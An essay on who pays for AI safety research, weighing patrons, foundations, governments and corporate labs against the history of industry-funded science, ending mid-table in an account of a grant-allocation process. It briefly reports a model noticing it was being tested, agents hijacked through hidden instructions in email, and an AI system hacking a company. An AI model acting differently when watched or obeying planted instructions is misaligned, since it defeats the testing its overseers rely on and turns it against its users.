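# Patronage, public funding and corporate labs as models for financing AI safety research

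## Why safety research needs a payer, and who the payers can be

AI safety research studies how to find, measure and prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It includes technical work on the systems, tests of particular models, and policy research. A few private donors pay for most of the work outside AI companies. Much of the rest takes place inside the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are examples), so these firms examine their own products. Neither arrangement is new. Princes, rich individuals, foundations, governments and industrial laboratories have all paid for science, on very different terms, and their record is a large part of the evidence on who should pay for AI safety research.

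### What the research looks like

Technical work often means changing how developers build a model. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, some of which might teach it things it shouldn't know. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which filtering the training data kept models from learning about biological threats.

Model testing means examining one finished system. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each, so Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how the model was disposed to act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research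 agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the episode.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an example of policy research, examines whether insurers, who would have to pay for the damage, could do part of a regulator's job for frontier AI.

Definitions of AI safety research differ. The Singapore agenda covers technical work only, while Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, count technical and policy research both before and after a product's release. They found that company research increasingly concentrates on the stages before release, so a definition that stops there will tend to overstate the companies' share. The wider definition is safer for questions about money, since somebody also has to pay for policy research and for studies of products already on sale.

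### Why markets pay too little for it

A public good, such as clean air, is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who don't pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI safety, whose benefits spread to everyone while the costs fall on whoever takes the precautions. A published safety finding fits the definition well. If one laboratory shows how to filter training data, every other developer can use the method, and the first laboratory can still use it too.

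Suppose a safety study costs 30 and would be worth 10 to each of five AI companies. Together they would gain 50, 20 more than the study costs, but no company would buy it alone, because it would spend 30 to get 10. If the five split the bill, each would pay 6 and come out 4 ahead. But a company that expects the other four to go ahead anyway does better by staying out, because it pays nothing and still gets its 10. The remaining four would then pay 7.5 each and come out 2.5 ahead. If a second company dropped out, the last three would pay 10 each and only break even. This free riding can prevent a purchase that would leave all five better off.

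A company that did the study would have trouble selling copies, even though four sales at a price of 8 would bring in 32 and the company would still have its own use of the findings. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Any buyer can also pass it on at almost no cost, which destroys the seller's monopoly. Patents help only partly, because using a discovery tends to reveal it. Even when the seller does manage to charge, the price is wasteful because it turns away readers who could have been given a copy at almost no cost.

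Arrow added the problem of risk. Nobody can know beforehand what a study will find, and insuring researchers against failure would weaken their incentive to succeed. He expected private enterprise to underinvest in research, especially basic research, whose results serve mainly as material for further research. Work on how a model arrives at its outputs is often of this kind. It may help another team build a better test later, but it is hard to charge that team for it.

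Companies that underpay for safety research may still fund some of it. If the study in the example were worth 35 to the largest of the five companies, that company would buy it alone and the other four would benefit without paying. Blomquist and colleagues discuss this possibility for states, using the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors who gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. A similar incentive may explain some of the safety research that big AI companies publish.

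Companies could also agree to fund safety research together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes joint safety research as one way out of a race to the bottom, and the Singapore agenda cites Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but still share safety information. Joint funding would solve the five companies' problem, but it would not account for benefits to anyone else. If the study cost 80 instead of 30, and was still worth 10 to each company and 100 to members of the public whom the product might otherwise hurt, its total benefit would be 150. Even if the five companies cooperated perfectly, they would turn it down because their own share of the benefit would be only 50. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues treat this as an ordinary market failure, since many AI harms fall on third parties and are not included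 in the maker's costs.

It is much harder to say how large the shortfall is in practice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have "more" or "much more" priority. This is evidence that a shortfall exists, but not of its size, because the respondents were not dividing up a budget.

Arrow's remedy was for government, or some other agency "not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", to pay. Richard Nelson had made a similar argument about basic research in 1959. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he stood by most of what he had written but had come to think the reasoning incomplete, because showing that markets do a job badly does not show that a university or a ministry does it well. That depends on how those institutions actually work, which has to be studied through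 history as well as theory.

### Safety work that sells, and safety work that does not

Companies willingly pay for some safety research. An office that lets an AI agent read its email wants to know that a stranger cannot take over the agent by hiding instructions in a message, and a developer who can offer that assurance will win customers. The Singapore agenda lists reliability and security among the main obstacles to the adoption of agents. But customers' demand for safety may rise or fall with how companies choose to make money, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

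Other research might show that a product needs an expensive fix or should not be sold at all. The *International AI Safety Report* describes one such case. Researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks were close to those of more reliable models, so routine testing would have missed the problem. A company whose customers like a friendly assistant has little reason to commission such a study and some reason to prefer that it not be done at all.

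Strauss and colleagues argue that such incentives shape what companies study and publish. They searched the titles and abstracts of 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities for high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial use. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with these subjects, but the figure for universities was only 6%. Universities have no product to protect, so the profit motive is unlikely to be the only cause. The researchers also give another explanation, that outsiders cannot get data on how people use these systems. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which is based on interviews with experts, quotes a policy manager at a non-profit who said that companies have business incentives to make their models look "extremely robust". The interviews also showed that industry has an advantage in data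 and research talent. Companies are therefore often in the best position to find problems with their models, but have the least to gain from finding them.

The two sorts of work are harder to separate than they sound. A safety test could turn out to be either, because a company will want the test if the model passes and may regret it if the model fails. Companies also sometimes publish awkward results themselves. For example, the Singapore agenda's source for Apollo's verdict on Claude 4.6 is Anthropic's own published account.

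Still, the second kind of research has no natural buyer. The people at risk are scattered, and most don't know they are at risk. A company might pay for evidence against a rival's product, but not against a method they both use. Insurers would have a reason to pay for it if the law made AI companies clearly liable for harm, but it is uncertain how far current liability law reaches.

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a donor who pays for work that AI companies would soon have done anyway has mostly saved the companies money. It also argues that companies would now do more of this work themselves, because they see stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety since the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI system hacked that company. If that is right, donors achieve the most by funding work that companies would not,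 though it is hard to know what companies would have done.

### Five kinds of payer

The main kinds of payer can be distinguished by whose money it is, who picks the research, who can stop publication, and who can end the support. A patron is a living person who pays from personal wealth and can decide alone. A foundation is a legally separate body with its own assets or committed money, whose staff choose grants under a stated purpose. A corporate laboratory is a research unit that a company owns. An independent intermediary takes money from a payer with a stake in the results, such as an industry, but chooses the research itself and does not need the payer's consent to publish.

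| Payer | Whose money is it? | Who picks the research? | Who can stop publication? | Who can end the support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patron | One living person's | The patron | Nobody, unless the agreement gives the patron a veto | The patron, at will |
| Foundation | The foundation's own, or money a donor has committed to it | Staff, under a stated purpose | Nobody, unless the agreement gives the foundation a veto | The trustees, or a donor who stops adding money |
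| Government | The taxpayers' | Officials or expert panels, within political priorities | The agency, for secret work and often for work by its own staff | Legislators or ministers |
| Corporate laboratory | The company's | Managers, with varying freedom for researchers | The company | The company |
| Independent intermediary | An interested company's or industry's | The intermediary | The intermediary, but not the payer | The payer, once its commitment runs out |

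Actual institutions don't always fit neatly into these categories. A foundation that depends on new money from one living donor every year has a foundation's staff, but its funding is as fragile as a patron's. The table omits universities because they mostly carry out research that somebody else pays for. Some do pay for research from their endowments, but that money is itself the legacy of earlier philanthropy, as Robert Conn of the Kavli Foundation remarked in the US National Academies' *The Endless Frontier* (2020).

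The question about publication has its own column because scientists have not always published. According to David (2001), in *From Keeping 'Nature's Secrets' to the Institutionalization of 'Open Science'*, secrecy was the rule in Europe until the late sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when scholars supported by court patronage developed a custom of rapid disclosure. He also observes that scientists in universities and company laboratories now use much the same methods but work under different rules about who may learn the results.

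The last column is easy to overlook because it matters only when something goes wrong. In the early 2000s the George W. Bush administration restricted federal money for embryonic stem cell research, and scientists sought private support, as Rockefeller University's *From Patronage to Policy* recounts. A payer with no control over any individual paper can still decide whether the research continues. A researcher can therefore be independent of a funder in some ways but not in others.

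### What the past can and cannot settle

We can't rank payers by counting their successes, because people mostly remember the funding that led somewhere. The March of Dimes is remembered for paying for the 1954 trials of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, but few historians have written about the research from those years that failed. A payer with three famous successes might have made ten grants or a thousand, so the number of successes doesn't show how often its grants succeeded.

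Different payers also fund different problems. Adam Falk, president of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, told the National Academies that philanthropies can accept more risk than government and can support subjects that fall between agencies, while government can spend far more. He added that foundation boards often want guaranteed success from risky projects. If a foundation's projects fail more often than a ministry's, it may simply have chosen harder ones. Funders have also almost never assigned research money at random. Patrons and companies chose people who already looked promising, so a brilliant result may owe more to the scientist than to the funder.

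Even with complete records, the return on safety research would be hard to calculate. Arrow thought the difficulties of calculating the return on research after the fact "formidable though possibly not insuperable", and he was writing about inventions, which produce sales figures. The best result of safety research is an accident that does not happen, which is harder to measure. Old cases can show how control over research worked: who chose the question, who read the draft, what the contract allowed, and what the payer did when the answer was unwelcome. Historians can often settle those points from letters and contracts.

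A good outcome here is a true finding about harm that reaches the public in time to matter, rather than a prize, a patent or even a great discovery. Soundly showing that a feared harm is absent also counts, because people can then turn their attention to other risks. Blomquist and colleagues point to a tension between sharing advances in safety and limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities, but a finding can reach the public without every detail being published. For example, a laboratory can announce that a model would help someone make a weapon without publishing the instructions.

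AI makes timing the hardest part of the test to meet. The *International AI Safety Report* describes systems that improve significantly from month to month and major laws that take years to pass. If a grant takes a year to arrange, the research it funds may be accurate but describe a model that few people still use.

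## What it means for research to be independent of its funder

Research is independent of its funder when the researcher can choose the question, control the methods and data, publish without the funder's consent, and keep working after producing a result the funder dislikes.

Funders can influence which researchers survive in a field in a way that no single paper shows. For example, drug companies once paid the cardiac researcher Robert Winkle to study medicines for irregular heartbeats. Holman and Bruner (2017) recount in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that the companies cancelled his contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously. Other researchers who heard about this could work out which questions would hurt their careers.

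A study's quality is separate from its independence, and company-sponsored trials are often well run. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of studies of drug and device trials, found that sponsored trials were 1.25 times as likely as others to have satisfactory blinding, which keeps the people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. It also found that sponsored trials favoured the sponsor's product more often.

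Independence also differs from neutrality, because a scientist who takes nobody's money may still badly want a particular answer. Money doesn't necessarily change the views of scientists who lack independence. Joel Morganroth, another heart researcher whom the drug companies supported, recommended much the same methods before and after he worked with them.

Disclosure tells readers who paid for a study, which helps them decide how far to trust it, but it gives the researcher none of the four freedoms. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not list the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. Listing them would have warned readers but would not have changed the five authors' interests.

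The hardest case for this definition is a study that is honest and sound but answers only the question its funder preferred. Coca-Cola has paid for much research on the link between inactivity and obesity. Suppose one of these studies is flawless, and the researchers had full control of the data and would have published any result. The study is independent in its conduct and publication but not in its choice of question. Readers should believe its findings about exercise. They would go wrong only if they looked at fifty such studies, saw few about sugar, and concluded that sugar matters little. An AI company could produce the same effect by funding good research on how to teach users to spot a chatbot's mistakes but none on whether the chatbot should be giving medical advice.

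Hardly any research is fully independent of its funder, since even a ministry that invites proposals on flood defence has picked the question. Independence is therefore a matter of degree. A funder's control over the question does most damage when the funder has an interest in keeping some things from being found out. The ministry usually has no such interest, because it does not lose money if the answer comes out one way rather than the other.

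### How a company can shape what becomes known

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can influence the study of their own products. Most of its cases come from social media, and few involve fraud. The cases were chosen to illustrate an argument, so they show that each kind of influence can happen but provide little evidence of how often it does.

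A company can withhold what it learns. Technology firms routinely collect data on their users, so they may discover a harm without looking for one. Their scientists usually sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. For example, Meta employees have told the US Congress that the company hid research on risks to children, while Meta says that any deletions protected minors' privacy.

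A company can also choose which results to publish. Facebook employees reported a large fall in hate speech after the company banned several important accounts at once. But the bans came during the protests of 2020, when hate speech had risen on every platform, and it later fell on every platform too. The bans may therefore not have caused the fall. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed. If a company tries ten useless measures, and each has a 5% chance of looking effective by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look effective. If the company publishes only the apparent successes, outsiders can't tell them from real ones.

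Design choices can bias a study before it begins. Many experiments on social media ask people to give it up for a few weeks, but any harm to mental health or politics may take years to build up and might not fade in a month. Participants also continue to live among people who use social media, so its effects may still reach them. Twitter tested whether fact-checking notes written by users reduced engagement with misleading posts, but it counted engagement only after a note had appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened.

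Choosing a statistical threshold is also part of designing a study, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the thresholds used in two studies linked to Meta. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no effect. An internal study of Facebook and well-being, published in 2010, accepted benefits as significant at p below 0.1. Later, Meta employees and academics studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook before the 2020 US election. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6%, with a raw p of 0.015. When the team corrected for the number of outcomes tested, they got q = 0.076 and reported the effect as not significant, though it would have met the earlier study's threshold of 0.1. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the team, told Nieman Lab that the estimate meant a drop of about one percentage point in the share of voters choosing Trump.

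The example is less damning for three reasons. Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, because a team that tests twenty outcomes at the usual threshold of 0.05 should expect one false alarm even if nothing has any effect. According to the abstract of the election study, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), the team also registered its threshold in advance, so nobody made the test stricter after seeing the result. And different people wrote the two papers, more than a decade apart. Still, the comparison shows that a body of research can hold good news to a lower standard of evidence than awkward news, even when each team keeps to its own rules.

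Companies can also draw attention away from their own part in a problem by funding real research into its other causes, as Coca-Cola did. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted studies of labels and prompts that discourage users from sharing false stories. These studies may well be useful, but they focus on the user's part in the problem and leave out the platform's design.

When a company denies access to its data, it affects even researchers who have never taken its money. X, formerly Twitter, told some academics to delete the data they held or pay $42,000 a month. Platforms often require researchers to delete any post that the company itself has removed, so their samples lack the worst content. Even when companies grant access, the data may be poor. Researchers in a data-sharing programme with Facebook waited almost two years for data, and learned only after several papers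 that it lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that this was deliberate. The shortage of AI usage data that Strauss and colleagues describe has a similar effect. A university group with a government grant may be completely independent of its funder and still need a company's permission to do its study.

Companies sometimes grant that permission to chosen partners. In the 2020 election project, the academic leaders could pick their team only from participants in Meta's earlier data-sharing programme, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". The researchers registered their plans in advance, but it later came out that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period. Preregistration committed only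 the researchers, so Meta could still change the platform they were studying.

### Bias without a dishonest researcher

Selective funding is the subtlest of these mechanisms because it can bias a whole field even when every scientist in it is honest. Holman and Bruner call it industrial selection. When researchers disagree about methods, a funder supports those whose methods already tend to produce the results it wants, then doesn't interfere with their work.

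Their historical case is the one in which Winkle lost his contracts. Irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, and many doctors in the 1980s therefore expected drugs that suppressed them to save lives. A cautious group around Bernard Lown at Harvard judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years and a lot of money. Others, Morganroth among them, measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks. Companies supported the quicker method. The researchers who used it published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, until even scientists with no company money were using it. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Estimates of the deaths they caused run to tens of thousands or more.

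Commercial pressure is not the only possible explanation, because a quick, cheap test would have attracted researchers anyway. Holman and Bruner therefore built a computer model in which money cannot change what anyone believes. Twenty simulated researchers try to work out whether a drug is better than no treatment. It is actually worse, with a success rate of 45% against 50% for no treatment. Each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials per round, shares the results and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Their methods differ, and some make the drug look better than it is. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer learns the method of an existing researcher, most often a productive one.

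A company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method makes a drug look good enough. Even modest payments made the researchers as a group much less likely to settle on the truth, and larger payments made it less likely still. The payments had no such effect when all the researchers used equally accurate methods, because the company had no less accurate researchers to select.

Suppose, for example, that a product causes a harm. Fifty research groups use a sensitive method that detects it 60% of the time, and fifty use a less sensitive method that detects it 20% of the time. Each group does one study a year. A funder who would rather not hear about the harm then doubles the output of the groups using the less sensitive method three times.

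| | Sharp studies | Blunt studies | Studies that find harm | Share that find harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any payment | 50 | 50 | 30 + 10 = 40 | 40% |
| After one doubling | 50 | 100 | 30 + 20 = 50 | 33% |
| After two | 50 | 200 | 30 + 40 = 70 | 28% |
| After three | 50 | 400 | 30 + 80 = 110 | 24% |

Nobody has cheated or hidden anything, and the number of studies that find harm has risen from 40 to 110. But a minister who hears that three in four studies found no harm will probably relax. If new researchers join groups in proportion to each group's output, as they do in the model, eight out of nine will now learn the blunt method.

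A careful reader could undo the damage by sorting the studies by method, because the sharp method still finds harm 60% of the time. But in a young field like AI safety, people often don't know which method is sharp, and a method that finds more harm might just give more false alarms.

Public money does not automatically correct this bias. When Holman and Bruner added a public funder to their model that supported the most productive researchers, the bias got worse, because company money had helped those researchers qualify. When the public funder ignored company-paid trials in judging applicants, the group did much better. Many of the company-funded heart researchers also held government grants. A foundation that selects researchers by their publication records could make the same mistake.

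The model leaves out the possibility that someone will pay for a decisive test. Someone did in the heart case, and several company-funded researchers played leading roles in the trial that showed the drugs were harmful. Industrial selection delayed that finding, with terrible consequences, but did not prevent it.

### What the statistics show

Medicine has the best figures, because trials usually name their sponsor and measure similar things. Cochrane's review covered 75 papers that compared sponsored studies with others, and *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that these papers drew on more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 40 of every 100 other studies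 reported that the product worked, about 51 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

Cochrane had only four papers on harms, the outcome that matters most for safety research. The ratio was 1.37, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, which is consistent with a large bias or none at all.

A company's trials might also succeed more often simply because it tests better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) accounts for this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals under different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only one of three with other funding. Across the sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved.

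Oostrom traced most of the gap to which trials were published. It shrank when she added unpublished trials, and it was smaller after 2005, when leading journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. She found no sign that sponsors had picked more favourable doses, patients or trial lengths, though she could check only the features that trials report. Her evidence is much stronger than a plain correlation, and it suggests that freedom to publish matters a great deal, at least for psychiatric drugs. She also confirmed the worry about plain correlations, since companies did tend to test more effective drugs and choose weaker comparisons.

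Social media researchers often don't disclose their ties to industry. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money, or collaborated with their staff. About 49% of the papers had such a tie, but only 20% mentioned one anywhere in the text. Among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journals' rules would cover.

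A small share of authors accounted for most of these ties. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any, and the top tenth had 79% of all the years of company support. Of the 80 academic editors, 34% had ties. From these figures and a small group of named reviewers, the researchers estimate that only one paper in five had no connection to the companies at any stage. That estimate is shaky, because reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't. A tie can also be as slight as having once written a paper with a Microsoft employee, so the 49% of papers with a connection are not necessarily biased.

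Papers with company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves work. Distraction would produce this pattern, but as the 2026 study stresses, the data don't show whether companies changed what researchers worked on or chose researchers who already preferred those topics. The pattern could also arise because misinformation experiments need more help from platforms.

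*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Papers often leave out gifts of computing power or access to models, so the real share is probably higher. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of those with company funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with public or non-profit funding and 2% of those with none.

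These numbers measure attention, not whether the findings suited the funder. Companies also release software and datasets that many researchers use and therefore cite. The correlation between funding type and citations was weak, at 0.133, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation, not the 13.3% that the paper gives. Company-funded papers did cite one another more than other papers cited them, but this tendency was even stronger among publicly funded papers and among unfunded ones. This is thin evidence that company money makes AI research inward-looking.

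### Is technology the new tobacco?

Critics of company funding for AI research often compare it with tobacco funding. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) makes the fullest version of this comparison. The tobacco industry set up a research committee in 1954 after bad publicity about cancer. According to the paper, the industry used grants to look responsible, gain influence over universities, steer researchers' choice of questions, and find sympathetic academics. The paper argues that technology companies' funding can have all of these effects too, whether or not anyone intends them.

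Abdalla and Abdalla used public CVs to trace funding from large technology companies to computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received money directly from these companies. Counting student fellowships and past jobs as well, 32 of the 33 had financial ties to them. These figures exclude 16 ethics researchers whose funding was unknown. With those 16 included, 39% were known to have direct funding and 65% to have some financial link.

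A comparison in the paper's own tables weakens its argument. Among all professors working on AI at the four universities, 48 of the 83 with known funding had direct company money. That is 58%, the same share as among the ethicists, so the tables give no sign that companies singled out ethicists. The companies may have been paying for AI research in general, at universities where they had many reasons to do so.

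Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge the limits of their analogy between technology and tobacco companies. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that proved their intentions, and nobody has comparable evidence about technology firms. Technology also does a lot of good, and its harms are harder to trace than a death from lung cancer. They chose the comparison partly because it provokes disgust, since colleagues who saw early drafts could not believe that funding might sway them. That may be an effective tactic, but disgust is a poor way to judge how much funding influences research.

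The analogy with tobacco understates how much researchers depend on technology companies. Scientists could study smokers without a cigarette company's help, but much research on platforms and AI systems requires data or tools that only the companies have.

Casper and colleagues draw a further lesson from tobacco and climate change. In both cases, industries only had to persuade governments that the evidence was still too uncertain to act on, not that their products were safe. The worked example above would be enough to create that doubt. But people with no company ties also demand more evidence, and sometimes they are right.

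### The case for company ties

Working with companies has advantages. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2005 study in which Magnus Gulbrandsen and Jens-Christian Smeby found that academics with industry funding publish more and can take up more novel topics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, though critical, do not want to cut universities off from industry, since partnerships can give academics data they could not otherwise get and help their ideas reach products. A safety researcher who can examine a company's newest model may learn much faster than an outsider could.

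The productivity finding has the same weakness as the findings against industry, since companies may pick academics who were already productive.

Dependence also makes it hard to know what researchers would choose if they were free. Aitken and colleagues sampled 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference on language processing and found that 87 used an existing trained model, nearly always one that industry had produced. The researchers might have chosen those models even if they had good alternatives, but without such alternatives there is no way to check. Aitken and colleagues do not claim to have proved that companies captured the field.

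The remedy depends on why company-funded research is biased. If the money changes how researchers work, contracts that protect their methods and their right to publish should remove much of the bias. But those contracts would not reduce the bias if companies mostly choose people whose honest work already suits them. In that case, someone else would have to choose whom to fund.

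## Individual patrons

Because patrons spend their own money and answer to nobody, they can act quickly and back projects that a committee would turn down. But a patron can lose interest, go bankrupt or die. According to David, scholars supported by European courts in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries could lose that support through a patron's whim, death or disgrace.

David argues that scholars' dependence on princes helped create the custom of open publication, because of what princes wanted from scholars and what they could not judge for themselves.

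### Why princes paid for open science

Rulers supported learned men partly for practical help with maps, artillery or land drainage, and partly for show. A famous philosopher at court, like a fine painter, made a ruler look magnificent and strengthened the ruler's claim to power. David calls these motives utilitarian and ornamental, and thinks the ornamental one dominated in the early history of modern science.

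The two motives had opposite effects on publication. A ruler who learned of a new trade route had good reason to keep it secret, but one who employed an astronomer for glory wanted all of Europe to hear about the astronomer's discoveries. Glory was also relative, so a ruler wanted a more famous astronomer than the rival court had.

In the sixteenth century, natural philosophers began to use more mathematics, and their patrons could no longer tell how able they were. A prince could judge a portrait himself but not a proof, and he would be embarrassed if he hired a fraud and even more so if he hired a heretic. Most patrons therefore relied on the judgment of other mathematicians. Scholars who wanted a place at court had to show that their peers respected them, so they announced results by letter, set one another public puzzles and competed in open contests. They could not build a reputation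 this way if they kept their best work secret. Alchemists of the same period kept their traditional secrecy, so the mathematicians' openness was not simply a product of the wider culture.

Reputation also gave scholars some bargaining power. Few courts paid well or reliably enough for a scholar to stop looking for other patrons. Economists call it common agency when one person works for several payers at once. Each patron knew that a scholar might use one court's money to impress another, so patrons had little reason to offer large rewards for exclusive service. Scholars therefore had good reason to publish for a wide audience instead of pleasing one prince.

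Scholars also benefited because their services to different courts were substitutes, so the more one court gained from a scholar, the less its rivals did. Suppose an astronomer needs 30 ducats a year to live and would bring 100 ducats' worth of glory to whichever court employs him. A single court could hire him for little more than 30. Two rival courts would bid against each other until the offer came close to 100, and he could ask for the freedom to publish as well as for money. An engineer might instead have a method of draining marshes that would be worth 100 ducats to each of two dukes, whoever paid for it. Each duke would like the other to pay, so the engineer might get 30 or nothing. The same free riding kept the five AI companies from buying a safety study.

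A donor who simply wants AI to be safe benefits from any good safety study, even if another donor pays for it. Such donors have less reason to compete for researchers, so having more of them will not necessarily raise researchers' pay or give them more freedom the way competition between noble courts did.

David (2004), in *Patronage, Reputation, and Common Agency Contracting in the Scientific Revolution*, a later version of the essay, treats rivalry among patrons as no less important than rivalry among scholars. He traces it to feudalism, which had left Europe with many small centres of power, and contrasts this with imperial China, which had the talent but not the open institutions. This single comparison is weak evidence because China and Europe differed in many other ways. The timing is also a problem, because Europeans founded at least 700 learned societies in the sixteenth century,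 mostly for interests broader than science, so scientists were joining a movement that others had started. David accepts this and claims only that patronage explains part of the change.

### Galileo and the Medici

In March 1610 Galileo announced in *Sidereus Nuncius* that he had seen moons around Jupiter. He named them the Medicean stars, after the family of Cosimo II de' Medici, Grand Duke of Tuscany. Galileo could make better telescopes than other people, and he urged Cosimo to send some to the other rulers of Europe so that they could see the moons for themselves. The telescopes advertised the Medici, but they also let foreign courts check Galileo's claim. That year he also corresponded with Johannes Kepler, an astronomer who was able to assess the discovery and was paid by a different patron, the emperor Rudolf II in Prague.

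This fits David's model well, though the case is unusually favourable. An ornamental patron would like to see the discovery of moons named after a duke published. The model gives less reason to expect support for a scholar whose discovery embarrassed the court, and many findings in safety research embarrass someone.

A patron who tolerates unwelcome results may still be unable to protect a researcher from a more powerful institution. In 1633 the Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo for defending the view that the Earth moves around the Sun, and the Medici could not prevent it.

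### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, funded the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of the FTX Foundation. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* recounts that when FTX collapsed amid fraud in November 2022, non-profits that had counted on promised grants did not get them. Many of these groups had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar.

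Some grantees also faced clawbacks, in which the people winding up a bankrupt business reclaim money it paid out before it failed, to repay its creditors. Suppose a donor promises a research group $600,000 over three years but fails after paying $200,000, which the group has already spent on salaries. The group loses the remaining $400,000, and if the first payment is clawed back, it also owes $200,000 that it no longer has. A Renaissance scholar could lose future income when his patron died, but the failure of FTX also put past income at risk.

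None of this depended on what the grantees had found. Even a group with full control over its research could have closed because of events at a company it had nothing to do with. Reading the grant agreement more carefully would not have helped much, because the risk came from the donor's finances.

Fraud made the damage worse, but a patron can fail without it. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations from legitimately earned shares in the AI company Anthropic, even if the whole industry crashed. Future payments might still stop. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that two of the largest patrons of AI safety research, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a fall in AI companies' value could hit several funders at once, and a group with two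 patrons would be less secure than it looked. A commenter on Chen's questions suggested that the money might matter less if AI companies lost value.

### One patron's money, several people's judgement

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. Part-time evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, judge projects, and the fund combines their views using the S-process, short for "simulation process". The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round with twelve recommenders and Tallinn as the only funder.

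Most applicants first apply for a smaller, faster grant. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's donors, about 40 people each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give in these grants. Recipients are guaranteed consideration in the next full round.

The recommenders then read the applications. For each project, they draw a curve showing how much each further dollar would be worth, rather than proposing a sum. The first dollars might pay for an essential researcher and later ones for a nicer office, so the curves slope downwards. The recommenders discuss the projects and adjust their curves. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.

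A computer program then gives out the money in small amounts. Each amount goes to the recommender whom the funder rates highest at that point, and then to the project that this recommender rates highest. The program can run many times, so everyone can see what would happen if the funder trusted one recommender more and another less. The funder can still adjust the grants at the end.

Suppose a funder has $1 million and two recommenders, Ann and Ben. For simplicity, assume every value falls by 1 for each $100,000 received.

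| Who is choosing | Choice | Value of the first dollar | Amount received | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Ann | 9 | $600,000 | 3 |
| Funder | Ben | 7 | $400,000 | 3 |
| Ann | Project X | 10 | $500,000 | 5 |
| Ann | Project Y | 6 | $100,000 | 5 |
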